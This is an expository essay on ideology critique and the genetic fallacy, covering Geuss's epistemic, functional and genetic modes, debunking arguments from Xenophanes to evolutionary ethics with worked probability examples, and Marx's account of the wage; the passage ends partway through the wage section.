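# Ideology critique and when the origin of a belief discredits it

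## What ideology critique is, and why it is accused of the genetic fallacy

Ideology critique is the practice of criticizing widely held beliefs by showing that they mislead people and help keep some in power over others. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels began it in the 1840s. The Frankfurt School, a circle of philosophers and social scientists around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, developed it from the 1930s on under the name of critical theory. The philosopher Raymond Geuss, who examined the school's claims in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), described its aim as "making agents aware of hidden coercion" (quoted in *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School*, 2013). This awareness is supposed to free people from the coercion and let them work out their true interests.

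Much ideology critique concerns where beliefs come from. The critic tells people that they hold a belief because they learned it from those who profit from their holding it. The obvious reply is that the belief might still be true. Logicians use the term "genetic fallacy" for inferring that a belief is true or false from its origin alone, and ideology critics are often accused of it. Whether the accusation is correct depends on what a critic means by calling a belief ideological and what she thinks its origin shows.

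### Two senses of "ideology"

Antoine Destutt de Tracy, a French aristocrat who had joined the Revolution, coined the word "ideology" in a prison cell during the Terror. He used it to name a science that would study how people come by their ideas, in order to give them better ones. Eagleton (1994), in the anthology *Ideology*, describes how Napoleon turned the word into an insult. Napoleon called Tracy and his friends "dreamers" and "windbags", and even blamed them for his defeat in Russia. Conservatives continued a similar usage and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made "ideology" a disparaging name for deliberate efforts to reform traditions and beliefs.

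Social scientists also use the word neutrally. Geuss calls this the descriptive sense in the chapter of his book that Eagleton reprints. In this sense, a group's ideology includes its members' beliefs, concepts, attitudes, motives and values, and even their rituals and works of art. Every human group has one. A narrower but still descriptive sense covers only the group's world-view, meaning those beliefs that are widely shared, fit together, concern matters like death and work, influence much of the members' conduct and are not easily given up.

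Ideology critics use "ideology" in the pejorative sense, to mean a widely shared set of beliefs, values or concepts that is defective in a way that helps sustain domination. According to Geuss, they start from the observation that people suffer from some delusion about themselves, their society or their interests. They want to rid people of this delusion.

The senses of "ideology" are easily confused. In *The Insidious Ambiguity of Ideology*, McGrath traces the popular notion that all thinking is ideological to a blend of three specialized meanings: self-serving rationalization (the Marxist sense), the pseudoscientific zeal of totalitarians, and a person's political outlook (the social scientist's sense). Everyone has an ideology in this last, descriptive sense, but it doesn't follow that anyone is deluded.

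The delusion is usually called false consciousness. Marx never used the term, as the socialist website Liberation School points out. Engels used it ten years after Marx's death, in *Engels to Franz Mehring*, a letter of 14 July 1893 to a German socialist. He conceded that he and Marx had concentrated on deriving political and legal ideas from economic facts and had neglected how such ideas come about. According to Engels, the thinker thinks consciously but "with a false consciousness", because he does not know his real motives and so imagines others. The thinker also takes his material from earlier thinkers and assumes that thought alone produced it.

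The letter's best example is Adam Smith's victory over the mercantilists, who had wanted the state to manage trade for the sake of national wealth. Engels saw this victory as the reflection in thought of changed economic facts, whereas people who suppose that capitalism is eternal think Smith's side discovered what had always been true. If they were right, Engels joked, Richard the Lionheart and Philip Augustus could have spared Europe five hundred years of misery by introducing free trade instead of going on crusade.

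In Engels's account, false consciousness is, strictly, the thinker's mistaken picture of his own thinking. An economist could be right about tariffs but wrong about what led him to his view. Later writers use the term more broadly. Buchanan and Levinson, in *Theories of Ideology*, call consciousness false when it includes beliefs that distort the social facts or mislead people about them. A definition that covers both usages would be a mistaken understanding of one's society, or of one's own reasons for holding a belief, that comes from one's place in that society.

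Scholars dispute whether Marx himself thought that ideology had to involve any such mistake. McCarney (1980) argues in *The Real World of Ideology* that he did not. On this reading, which McCarney admits goes against the established one, Marx cared about the role of ideas in class struggle and was indifferent to their merits as knowledge.

### Geuss's three modes of criticism

Falsehood may not be what makes a belief ideological. Geuss distinguishes epistemic, functional and genetic accounts of what does, each with a corresponding mode of criticism. We can illustrate the differences with a household whose members all believe that "father knows best", so that his judgment settles whatever matters.

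**Epistemic critique** finds fault with a belief as knowledge, for example because the evidence doesn't support it. But most of the delusions that interest ideology critics are not plain errors of fact, and Geuss lists four other faults.

People may mistake the kind of claim they are making, above all by presenting a value judgment as a statement of fact. "Father knows best" sounds like a description of what he knows, but in practice it means that the others ought to do as he says. (Geuss's own example is the early positivists' complaint about theology. They held that claims about gods cannot be knowledge because observation cannot test them. They did not object to religious belief that was not presented as knowledge.) People may also mistake something social for something natural. If this family supposes that men are born to run households, its members treat an arrangement that they maintain,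 and could change, as beyond their control. People may mistake the interest of one part of a group for the interest of the whole, as when the family sees a move to another city for father's career as a move for the good of the family. And they may overlook that a belief is self-fulfilling. If only father ever handles the money, only father will learn how to. Geuss sees nothing wrong with holding such a belief as long as one knows that it is self-fulfilling, but he objects to using it to justify the treatment that makes it true.

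**Functional critique** examines what accepting a belief does. In its most important version, a belief is ideological because it supports or justifies unjust practices, exploitation or domination. Geuss lists two other versions, in which a belief is ideological because it holds back the growth of a society's productive powers or because it masks the society's contradictions, for instance by drawing attention away from them. All three apply to the household. While everyone believes that father knows best, nobody asks to see the bank statements, the daughter with a talent for business never works in the family shop, and a conflict over who controls the money is mistaken for a quarrel about manners.

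Beliefs that make an exercise of power seem rightful are usually called legitimation. Other beliefs can keep rulers in power without making their rule seem rightful. A population may believe, for example, that its rulers are strong and ruthless and that resistance is hopeless. Geuss remarks that such a belief keeps the rulers in place, but hardly anyone could use it to justify their rule. Similarly, in a household, "father flies into a rage if you cross him" keeps everyone obedient, but "father knows best" makes their obedience look proper.

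The functional critic also needs an account of domination (*Herrschaft* in the German literature), and Geuss shows how hard it is to give one. If domination is the power to frustrate what people want, every society has to exercise it, and so does every parent. If it is such power when the people under it accept its claim to be legitimate, that claim may be valid. If we add that some people have much more of this power than others, Marxists themselves hold that at certain stages of history a society could not have kept going without that kind of inequality. Finally, if domination means more unequal power than a society needs to maintain itself, Geuss still asks why it should always be illegitimate, and he does not answer. A belief's effect on power therefore does not count against the belief unless the critic can also say what is wrong with that power.

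A harmful effect doesn't make a belief false either. People might reasonably want to give up a belief because it is cruel or because it frustrates them, without thinking it mistaken. Geuss concludes that a belief with bad effects is a delusion only if people must be unaware of those effects to keep believing it. In *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, Roberts (2024) rejects a recent functional account, on which ideology obscures people's political agency and legitimizes the governing class, as "worthless" and without basis in any realistic analysis of exploitation or domination.

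**Genetic critique** looks at how people came to hold a belief, or why they go on holding it. Geuss gives three examples. The later Engels, as the sociologist W. G. Runciman reads him, held that beliefs are ideological when the believer's social situation causes them by way of his interests. For the sociologist Karl Mannheim, ideological beliefs express the experience of a particular class. The Frankfurt School compared social theory with psychoanalysis and saw ideologies as collective rationalizations, which people accept for reasons they could not acknowledge. A genetic critic of the household might point out that the children learned "father knows best" from their father, and that the mother clings to it because she gave up a career for this marriage and doubting his judgment now would hurt too much.

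Geuss finds this mode the most puzzling of the three. An unsavory history may be a reason to examine a belief more carefully than usual, but it is not yet a reason to reject it. On Mannheim's view, an outlook may suit only the needs of the class it arose in. Outsiders may then set it aside because it is inappropriate to them, but they could have noticed that without knowing any history.

Later summaries do not always divide the modes of critique as Geuss did. Buchanan and Levinson credit the three modes to him but describe epistemic critique as the charge that defective processes form and spread the beliefs. Geuss places how people form a belief in the genetic mode and limits the epistemic mode to faults in the belief itself and in its support. Buchanan and Levinson also add a causal claim to the functional mode, that ideologies exist *because* they support unjust orders, while Geuss's definition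 requires only that they do support them. If a critic says that the mother believes in father out of wishful thinking, Buchanan and Levinson can call that an epistemic criticism. On Geuss's scheme it is a genetic one, and the critic can expect to be accused of the genetic fallacy.

Most ideology critics want to combine the modes. They say that a belief is mistaken, that it keeps certain people dominant, and that it survives for that reason. Geuss thinks any interesting theory of ideology will assert some connection of this kind. But the claims are still distinct, and evidence for one is not by itself evidence for another.

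### The fallacy

In the 1930s, researchers in Nazi Germany found that smoking harms bystanders, and they coined the German word for passive smoking. When other countries considered smoking bans much later, the tobacco industry quickly brought up this history as an argument against them. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), which gives this example, says the argument fails because there is overwhelming evidence for the harm of smoking that does not come from the Nazis.

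The American philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel introduced the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934, according to Srinivasan in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*. They used it for two errors. The first is to assume that what is logically simplest must have come earliest in history, and so to make up a story about how the first human beings invented language or contracted to set up a government. The converse error is to suppose that an account of how a science, an art or an institution actually developed can replace an analysis of its structure. Srinivasan notes that the first error is chiefly a problem for people who tell an origin story to justify something, as Hobbes and Locke did with the state. Critics who tell one to discredit something face the objection that they have substituted history for analysis.

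Neither error is quite what people now mean by "genetic fallacy". Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes how the term's meaning has widened from a confusion about scientific theories to almost any attempt to judge a belief by its source. Logic textbooks still disagree over whether it covers praise as well as blame. Klement thinks the usual explanation, that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its merits, would apply equally to both. Klement's example is a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study has shown that she would otherwise lose her seat. Her motive doesn't show that the position is wrong. If she had taken it even though it lost her campaign contributions, we might admire her courage, but that wouldn't show that the position was right.

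The standard explanation of what is wrong with the genetic fallacy comes from *Experience and Prediction* (1938), in which Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, separated the "context of discovery" from the "context of justification". The terms are his, though Richardson observes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* that the idea is older. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, explains the distinction with Reichenbach's example of a physicist. Psychology, sociology and history study how the physicist hits on a new theorem, while logic deals with how she then presents it to the public, reconstructing her reasoning to show how the facts support it. On this view, the genetic fallacy is treating facts about discovery as if they were facts about justification.

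Reichenbach had more than logical tidiness at stake. He wrote the book in Istanbul in 1933, after losing his post in Berlin, and Srinivasan reports that he seems to have wanted an answer to the Nazis' condemnation of theories of "Jewish origin", his own among them. If the identity of a theory's inventor has no bearing on its merits, there is no such thing as a Jewish theory to condemn. (Srinivasan adds, drily, that if Reichenbach was right then this piece of history is of no philosophical interest.)

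The two contexts can overlap, however. A clunking noise makes a driver believe that her car needs servicing, and the noise is also her evidence that it does. Ward, who takes the example from Larry Wright, points out that defenders of the distinction can accept this. In their view, a cause of a belief may also support it, if someone has shown independently that it does. They reject the assumption that a cause automatically supports the belief it produces.

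Geuss grants that rejecting a scientific statement because of its origin commits the genetic fallacy. He thinks genetic critique can succeed only if ideologies differ from scientific statements, and he looks for the difference in motives that people could not keep acting on if they admitted to them.

### Four things an origin might affect

The origin of a belief may be relevant or irrelevant to at least four separate questions: whether the belief is true, whether there are good reasons for it, whether a particular person holds it for those reasons, and whether that person endorses it. Saying simply that the origin is irrelevant is too blunt, because it doesn't specify which question is meant.

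**Truth.** A belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat, whatever caused the belief. But a belief's origin can be evidence that it is true. Klement argues that if the cat's being on the mat is part of what caused the belief, then the belief is true, and if the belief came from a process that usually gets things right, such as looking from a few feet away in good light, then it is probably true. It is much harder to use a belief's origin as evidence that it is false. Someone who consults a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, will be right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from an eight-ball does not make it likely to be false. The source would have to be wrong more often than it is right, and few sources are. Klement suggests teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe as an example.

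If a belief's only support is the answer of a Magic 8-Ball, it has little justification, even if it is true. A belief's origin can therefore affect whether it is justified without affecting whether it is true. But this is easy to fix, since anyone can look for better support, as doctors did for the belief that smoke is dangerous. A critic who uses a belief's history to argue that it is unjustified must therefore also address whatever else supports it.

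There may be good reasons for a belief even if the people who hold it don't hold it for those reasons. The economist Thomas Malthus held that an economy needs unproductive consumption, meaning spending by people who produce nothing, in order to grow. In another essay in Eagleton's anthology, Jon Elster asks why Malthus believed this. John Maynard Keynes thought good economic arguments had persuaded him, while Marx thought Malthus belonged to the unproductive classes and wanted to justify their existence. Elster rejects the common view that we needn't look for a belief's social causes once we have adequate reasons for it. The reasons may be excellent, but Malthus may not have believed for those reasons, and only a study of how he came to the belief could tell. If Marx was right, we learn something about Malthus, but this doesn't count against his theory.

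People endorse a value, rather than merely have it, when they accept it for reasons they can acknowledge. Even a person who has never thought about her reasons might learn where one of her values came from and find that she stands by it, or that she cannot. The origin does not determine which, but she may need to know it before she can find out.

These four do not always go together in a single belief. Suppose that the father in the household really is its best judge of money, and that twenty years of careful accounts in his desk would prove it. His daughter has never read them, and believes in his judgment because her grandmother told her to when she was four. Her belief is true, and there are good reasons for it, but she does not hold it for those reasons. It is still open whether she would endorse it. If she read the accounts, she might go on trusting him, now on grounds she could give,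 or she might agree that he is good with money but decide that this was never a reason for him to settle everything else. A critic who tells her only about the grandmother has discovered where her belief came from, but has not shown that the father is bad with money or that she would give up her trust in him if she knew its origin.

A way of thinking can also have flaws other than falsehood. *History and the Critique of Social Concepts* examines genealogies, which are accounts of how a belief, value or concept arose, told in order to assess it. It argues that many genealogies do commit the genetic fallacy, but that theorists have wrongly assumed a claim deserves criticism only if it is false. Concepts, for instance, can be criticized too.

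The ideology critic therefore has to show more than where a belief came from. To say that "father knows best" serves the father, she needs evidence of what the others do because they believe it, and of who gains. To say that the daughter does not truly endorse it, she also needs some idea of what the daughter would think if the daughter knew what the critic knows. The same difficulty arises with the Greeks' picture of their gods, a worker's belief that the wage is fair, or an opinion somebody formed while talking to an AI system. In each case, we have to ask what the belief's origin shows, what it leaves open, and what else we would need to know before saying that the belief serves someone's interests and that the people who hold it do not really endorse it.

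## Gods in human form: beliefs whose causes have no link to the truth

Xenophanes of Colophon, a Greek poet and philosopher of the sixth century BC, noticed that people's gods look like the people who worship them. The Ethiopians, he wrote, give their gods dark skin and snub noses, and the Thracians give theirs blue eyes and red hair. He added that if horses and cattle had hands and could paint, each would paint gods that looked like its own kind. He was criticizing Homer's gods, who have human bodies, wear clothes and, as he complained elsewhere, steal and commit adultery.

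Xenophanes gave one of the oldest surviving debunking arguments, which claim that a belief loses its justification because of what caused it. Srinivasan takes him to be explaining Greek theology by the vanity of worshippers who want gods like themselves, and sees little in today's evolutionary debunking arguments that is not already in his.

Xenophanes' remark about the horses does not show that Homer was wrong. Gods might exist and happen to look like Greeks, and ruling this out because their worshippers were vain would be the genetic fallacy. Xenophanes believed in one greatest god, unlike mortals in body and thought, but he needed other grounds for that belief, because his remark is equally compatible with Homer's gods, his own god and no god.

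The example of the horses suggests that the Greeks' belief in human-shaped gods had a truth-indifferent origin, meaning a cause that would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Srinivasan's term "alethic indifference" (from the Greek for truth) is somewhat broader and covers any cause that we have no independent reason to think tends to produce true beliefs about the matter. A critic can more easily show that we lack such a reason than that the Greeks would have held their belief whether or not it was true.

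*When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, following the philosopher Guy Kahane, gives the argument two premises. The first is that a process that does not track the truth explains our belief, so we would hold it even if it were false. The second is that we should abandon a belief if we learn this about it. Suppose you believe that sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learn that you have caught a virus that causes this belief. The discovery removes your reason for staying indoors without showing that sunlight is harmless.

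### Feuerbach's bird and Freud's illusions

Ludwig Feuerbach, a German philosopher whom the young Marx read closely, developed Xenophanes' joke into a theory in *The Essence of Christianity* (1841). If a bird had a god, he wrote, it would have wings, because a bird knows nothing better than having wings. In the same way, people take what they value most in human beings, such as reason, love and justice, remove the limits these have in any one person, and worship the result as a separate being. Feuerbach thought this harmed them, because they denied having themselves the qualities they credited to God.

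He concluded that God is nothing but human nature, which goes further than his explanation allows. A Christian can accept that God resembles what is best in people but explain the resemblance by the claim in Genesis that God made people in his image.

Sigmund Freud was more careful. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), he traced religion to helpless people's wish for a father who would protect them, but he distinguished illusions from errors. He called a belief an illusion if a wish plays a large part in why someone holds it. Aristotle's belief that vermin come from dung was an error, whereas Columbus's belief that he had found a new route to the Indies was an illusion, because he so much wanted to have found one. An illusion can be true. A girl of modest family may have the illusion that a prince will marry her, and this has occasionally happened. Freud accordingly said that most religious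 doctrines could be neither proved nor refuted, though he found it striking that they describe the world just as we would wish it to be.

He also had an odder account, in which a "primal horde" of sons killed their father, and their repressed guilt, passed down the generations, turned into belief in God. The Blog of the APA essay says that few scientists would take this story seriously today, but argues that it would damage religious belief if it were true, because repressed guilt does not tend to lead people to the facts. A debunker therefore has to show both that the belief arose in the way described and that this way of arising has no link to the truth.

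The essay's preferred explanation comes from the cognitive science of religion. Our ancestors had more to lose by missing an enemy than by imagining one, so we evolved to detect agents too readily. We hear a rustle in the leaves and suspect somebody is there, and when we find nobody, we may suspect somebody invisible.

None of this makes religion an ideology in the pejorative sense. Xenophanes explained the gods by a vanity that kings and shepherds share. To show that belief in Homer's gods served the kings, a critic would need evidence of what the shepherds did because they held that belief. Freud comes closer to describing an ideology, since he thought that religion compensates people for the hardships society imposes, and people who expect compensation may put up with more hardship. But the wish for a father does not establish that religion has this effect. We also can't infer from the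 wish whether believers endorse their belief. A widow who learns that she believes in heaven because she misses her husband may discover that she has other reasons, or that she had only the wish.

### What an origin does to the odds

We can calculate how much credibility a belief loses when we learn that its cause has no link to the truth. Suppose we start at even odds that a claim is true, then learn that a certain process led somebody to believe it. To find the new odds, we multiply the old odds by the probability that the process produces the belief if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it does so if the claim is false.

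Suppose we start out 50% confident in a claim. If the process yields the belief 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 4 to 1, and our confidence should rise to 80%. If the process yields the belief 80% of the time either way, the ratio is 1 to 1, and we should stay at 50%, because the fact that somebody believes the claim is then evidence neither for nor against it. Separate evidence that favors the claim by 4 to 1 would still raise our confidence to 80%.

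The critic would need to show that a belief came from a process that is wrong more often than right to push our confidence below 50%. Klement's example is teenagers who believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. If a process yields the belief 20% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false, we should be only 20% confident.

The 50% also depends on the probability we started with. Someone who initially thought it 10% likely that a loving father runs the universe, because a universe could be so many other ways, stays at 10% on learning that people believe it out of a wish. This is perhaps the most charitable way to read Freud's remark about how well religion matches our wishes. If the match counts against religion at all, it is because a universe that suits us so well was improbable to begin with, and our wishing for one gives us no reason to revise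 that probability.

Evidence that is supposed to restore a belief must also be independent of the process that produced the belief. A proof that there is no largest prime number is still valid if you learned it while drunk or from a Nazi. The traditional argument that nature looks designed is more vulnerable. According to the Blog of the APA essay, the same evolved habits that incline people to believe in gods also make nature look designed to them. If nature would look designed to us just as often in a world without God, the appearance of design isn't evidence either way, and the probability that God exists stays at 50%.

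Believers can dispute the figures. The theologian John Calvin held that God gave people a special sense for detecting the divine, in which case they believe because God exists. But even if God did help cause their belief, it could still be weak evidence. Suppose that 95% of people would believe in God if God existed, because of this sense, and 80% would believe even if God didn't exist, because of the rustling leaves. Their belief then raises our confidence that God exists only from 50% to about 54%. Calvin's reply works only if there would be far fewer believers without God, and the psychologists' explanation, if it is right, counts against that.

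In *The Archimedean Urge* (2015), Srinivasan points out that a belief's origin is rarely all the evidence we have. Suppose Mary tells the truth exactly half the time, and she says that Liz is in Hawaii. On Mary's word alone, the chance that Liz is there is 50%. If you have just seen Liz in Oxford, the chance is much lower, and Mary's habits hardly matter. A sceptic may answer that you only *seem* to have seen Liz. Srinivasan replies that if he allows only how things seem to people as evidence, he is on the way to doubting everything, including his own account of where beliefs come from.

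### Safety, and two objections to it

The arithmetic needs figures that nobody has for the Greeks, so philosophers have looked for a general principle to determine which origins stop a belief from counting as knowledge. One candidate is that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. The Greek's belief fails this test, but so does your belief that you are not a brain in a vat, with a scientist feeding you experiences of an ordinary life. If you were one, you would still believe that you weren't. If that means you don't know that you aren't one, you arguably don't know that you have hands either.

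Srinivasan thinks debunkers do best with a principle called safety. Under this principle, you know something only if you could not easily have come to a false belief about it by a sufficiently similar method. Your belief that you have hands is safe, provided that you could not easily have been a brain in a vat. A belief formed by wishful thinking is unsafe even when it is true, because wishful thinking could easily have led you to a false one.

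The principle needs an adjustment for truths that could not have been false, which may include the existence of God. Without it, a belief in such a truth would pass the test however someone arrived at it. In Srinivasan's example, someone bad at arithmetic guesses that 236 and 582 make 818. Her answer is right and could not have been wrong, but by guessing she could easily have come to believe a different one. The adjusted principle requires that you could not easily have come to believe the opposite by a similar method.

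This fits Xenophanes' example well. A Greek who believes whatever his neighbors believe about the gods would have believed in red-haired gods if he had grown up in Thrace. The debunker only has to prove that any influence the gods had on Greek beliefs was too unreliable to give the Greeks knowledge, not that the gods had no influence at all.

Srinivasan nevertheless rejects the argument, because it depends on what we count as the same method. She imagines a critic who tells her that she holds her feminist views only because of leftist indoctrination, and that with another education she would have held others. She answers that her method is to reflect on women's experiences, including her own, with the help of feminist theory, rather than to believe what she was taught, and that people who reach patriarchal views use a worse method. The critic objects that she can call it worse only if she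 assumes that feminism is true, but he must himself assume that her views are not knowledge in order to treat the two methods as one. We can make practically any belief count as unreliable by describing its method broadly enough, and any belief count as reliable by describing its method narrowly enough. The Greek could likewise say that he relies on poets whom the Muses instruct, and that the Thracians do not.

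This difficulty is worse in some cases than in others. People who use a Ouija board, on which a moving glass spells out messages, may say that their method is to ask the dead. Psychologists say that they push the glass with small muscle movements they don't notice. To choose between these descriptions, we could blindfold the participants, turn the board round and see whether the glass still spells out messages. We don't need to settle beforehand whether ghosts exist. Nobody has found a comparable test for the Muses or for moral reflection.

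The other objection is that the debunker's argument defeats itself. If beliefs that depend on upbringing are unjustified, so is belief in the safety principle. Srinivasan observes that people are much more likely to accept that principle if they have recently studied philosophy at Oxford. Some debunkers reply that good scientific practice supports their premises. She grants that it supports a general concern with reliability, but scientists have never tested anything as specific as the safety principle.

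As Srinivasan says, a self-defeating argument may still have a true conclusion. It may also trouble people who accept its premises. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus used arguments he didn't believe in to show other people that, by their own premises, they knew nothing. The self-defeat objection also works only against someone who distrusts every belief that depends on upbringing. Xenophanes could distrust pictures of gods without distrusting principles of reasoning, if he could say what was wrong with the pictures in particular.

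### Disagreement, priming and independent reasons

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried") and truths that depend on the world, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that he seemed to believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

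White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, doubts that the origin of Cohen's belief itself discredits it. According to Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, White argues that Cohen should worry because intelligent people with the same evidence disagree with him. White considers a version of the case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would reject the distinction. White accepts that Cohen should still worry, but thinks the reason is still disagreement, now with hypothetical students.

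On White's view, Xenophanes' Thracians are a more serious problem for the Greeks than his horses are. The Thracians actually disagreed with the Greeks about what gods look like, whereas the horses would disagree only if they could paint. White doubts that merely possible disagreement should bother us, since it is always possible that somebody disagrees.

Vavova replies that a belief can be suspect even when nobody disagrees with it. If a dictator has brainwashed everyone, nobody dissents, but that agreement doesn't make their beliefs more credible. In Vavova's account, disagreement and suspicious origins are both evidence that we may have made a mistake, and either can exist without the other. The example of the horses therefore still matters, because it shows that what a painter's gods look like depends on what the painter looks like. This would be worrying even if the Greeks were the only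 people on earth.

But everybody's beliefs have irrelevant influences, so Vavova needs to say which ones matter. In one example, you read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people as part of an experiment. You find the evidence for it overwhelming and buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that they used subliminal images to prime half the participants to read the data in a particular way, and that all of those participants believed what they had been primed to believe. They can't tell you which half you were in.

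You can't reasonably answer that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you were therefore in the unprimed half. The experimenter need not worry. Somebody might have primed her too, but only in the sense that anyone might be a brain in a vat, whereas you have evidence that puts your chance of having been primed at 50%. Using the earlier figures, suppose that unprimed readers come to the belief 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false, while primed readers come to it 80% of the time either way. Your confidence should then fall from 80% to about 62% if the chance that you were primed is 50%, to about 68% if it is 30%, and to about 56% if it is 70%.

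Vavova's principle is that we must revise a belief to the extent that we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken about it. "Independent" means that we set aside the belief and the arguments for it while we judge how likely we are to be wrong. The principle does not rule out every belief that depends on upbringing, because the mere possibility of error does not require revision. Vavova thinks Cohen probably does have to revise his belief. He had picked Oxford over Harvard because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts, and he thought the two universities equally good at training philosophers. They taught opposite views, so at least one view was wrong, and he had no independent reason to think that the mistake was Harvard's.

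A Greek who had traveled would be in much the same position. Apart from his beliefs about the gods, he had no reason to think that Greeks were better placed than Thracians to know what gods look like, and he had some reason to think that both peoples had modeled their gods on themselves. He should have become less confident that Zeus has a beard, but he didn't have to conclude that Zeus has no beard or doesn't exist.

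Srinivasan describes a case that challenges this principle. You consider your friend Robert's judgment as good as your own, but then you discover that he thinks homosexuality is immoral. You discuss it, but neither of you can persuade the other. Srinivasan finds it plausible that you should conclude that Robert's judgment is impaired on this one question, even though your only reason is that homosexuality is not immoral. If she is right, we may sometimes use a disputed belief to dismiss evidence against it, but Robert can reason the same way about you.

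### Genealogical luck

People who still believe they are right in such a case must think they were lucky to form their beliefs in a way that led to the truth. Srinivasan calls this genealogical luck. Often there is nothing strange about it. William Paley, an English clergyman who argued that living things show signs of design, died four years before Darwin was born. We know better than Paley did partly because we were born later.

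We can be fairly sure, however, that Paley would have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence, whereas a Christian can't expect to convert a Hindu by producing more evidence. Both may be equally sincere and careful. The Christian can say only that Christianity is true and she believes it, so she must be the lucky one. Srinivasan thinks this reasoning can be legitimate, and she believes she knows that she is lucky in her feminism. But it can't help someone who has already lost confidence in her belief, because it assumes that the belief is true.

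Claiming this kind of luck can also sound arrogant, and Srinivasan notes that people have often used such claims to justify dominating those they considered unlucky. She thinks it matters who makes the claim. It troubles her when Westerners who want to spread democracy with tanks and drones think themselves lucky in their values, but not when Black women say that being subordinated has taught them something about their society that others miss. This is a moral reason for treating the two claims differently. To show that one is also better supported, we would still need to explain how a person's position gives her evidence that others lack. Features such as race, gender and class uncontroversially affect what people believe. Brinkerhoff (2024), in *Not So Irrelevant*, finds that two branches of current epistemology seem to recommend conflicting views of how these features bear on what people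 should believe.

### Morality, and truths that depend on believers

The best-known debunking arguments today have the same form as Xenophanes' but concern morality. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce argued in 2006 that evolution gave us our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive and cooperate, which those beliefs could have done whether or not they were true. Our eyesight also evolved, but an animal benefits from seeing correctly where a predator is. It is less clear how our ancestors would have benefited from their moral beliefs being true, rather than merely helping them get along. However, *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on both Street's and Joyce's hypotheses about how morality evolved.

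Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, objects that even if the debunker is right about the history, she lacks a principle that would show we should give up our moral beliefs. If the principle is that we must give up any belief for which we have no independent reason, we must give up far more than morality, since we can't, for example, give a reason for trusting our senses without using them. If the principle is that we must give up only the beliefs we have good reason to think mistaken, the debunker has to show that evolution probably led us to the wrong moral beliefs, and it is hard to see how she could if she may not assume anything about which moral beliefs are right. The Greek can set aside his picture of Zeus and still have plenty left to reason with, but someone who sets aside all her moral beliefs at once may have nothing left by which to judge whether evolution led her to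 the right ones.

Street's own target was moral realism, the view that moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks. She escapes the argument by rejecting that view. If what is valuable depends on what people value, then people's well-formed beliefs about value can't be wildly wrong, whatever caused them. Srinivasan calls this kind of reply internalism and finds it in theology too. The philosopher of religion John Hick held that the main religions are all legitimate ways of experiencing a single divine reality, and that their claims are true relative to those ways. On this view, massive religious error is impossible, and no one has to claim that they were lucky enough to find the true religion.

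Extending Hick's view to Xenophanes' Greeks and Thracians would rescue the beliefs of both, but hardly in a way that either would welcome. The Greek thought that Zeus had a beard, not that he had one relative to Greece. Internalism would also make things harder for an ideology critic, who could no longer say that a whole society's best-considered values were mistaken. She could say only that the society had not considered its values well, for example because some people had kept others from hearing the objections.

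Philosophers still disagree about whether a belief's origin bears on its rational standing. Ratcliffe (2025), in *Out of the Fly-Bottle*, an Oxford thesis, lists White, Srinivasan and Vavova as sceptical that it does, and cites Brian Leiter (2023) for an unambiguous defense of the view that it does. Vavova fits awkwardly in this list, having argued that evidence of a bad influence sometimes does undermine a belief. Ratcliffe himself thinks that some histories plainly undermine beliefs, and asks whether we ought to be anxious about this. He answers that the anxiety is a social problem, which philosophy cannot solve by itself. It comes from people's alienation from the often oppressive ways of life they happen to be born into. Because they take their society's arrangements as given, they expect their ways of thinking to be necessary too, and become anxious when they discover that these depend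 on accidents of history. Ratcliffe considers the anxiety legitimate and expects it to last until society changes, but he also thinks seeing how things might be otherwise is a first step toward changing them.

Ratcliffe's answer may explain why a student is so upset to learn that she would have been a Hindu if she had grown up next door. But she could fully accept this explanation of her worry and still want to know whether she has any good reason to remain a Christian.

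## The wage contract: explaining beliefs by whom they serve

A factory worker in Victorian England receives three shillings for a twelve-hour day. With twelve pence to the shilling, she and her employer both think of her work as selling for threepence an hour. They may disagree about whether that is enough, but neither thinks she does any of the work for nothing. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx used these figures to argue that half of her work is unpaid, and that the wage itself keeps her from noticing.

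Her belief clearly suits somebody, unlike the Greeks' picture of their gods. If she thinks her employer has paid for everything she did, she has one less reason to strike. Marxists have often gone further and said that workers hold such beliefs *because* the beliefs keep capitalism going. This claim about where the beliefs come from is much harder to support than the claim that they suit employers.

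### Twelve hours' work for six hours' pay

Marx assumed that the value of a product depends on how much labor it takes to make. In his example, an hour of labor creates sixpence of value, so a worker creates six shillings in a twelve-hour day, but she receives only three. On Marx's account, her employer still pays the full value of what he buys, because he buys her labor-power, meaning her capacity to work, rather than her labor. If it takes six hours of labor to produce what she needs to live and stay fit for work for a day, then a day's labor-power is worth three shillings. The value she creates in six of her twelve hours replaces her wage, and her employer keeps what she creates in the other six.

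Marx needed this distinction because he thought the ordinary phrase "the value of labor" made no sense. If labor measures value, then the value of twelve hours' labor is twelve hours' labor, which is circular. If she did sell her labor at its value, she would get six shillings for producing six shillings' worth, and her employer would make no profit. If she got less, the exchange would break Marx's starting rule that things exchange at their values. If she sells labor-power instead, the exchange can be equal and still leave the employer a profit.

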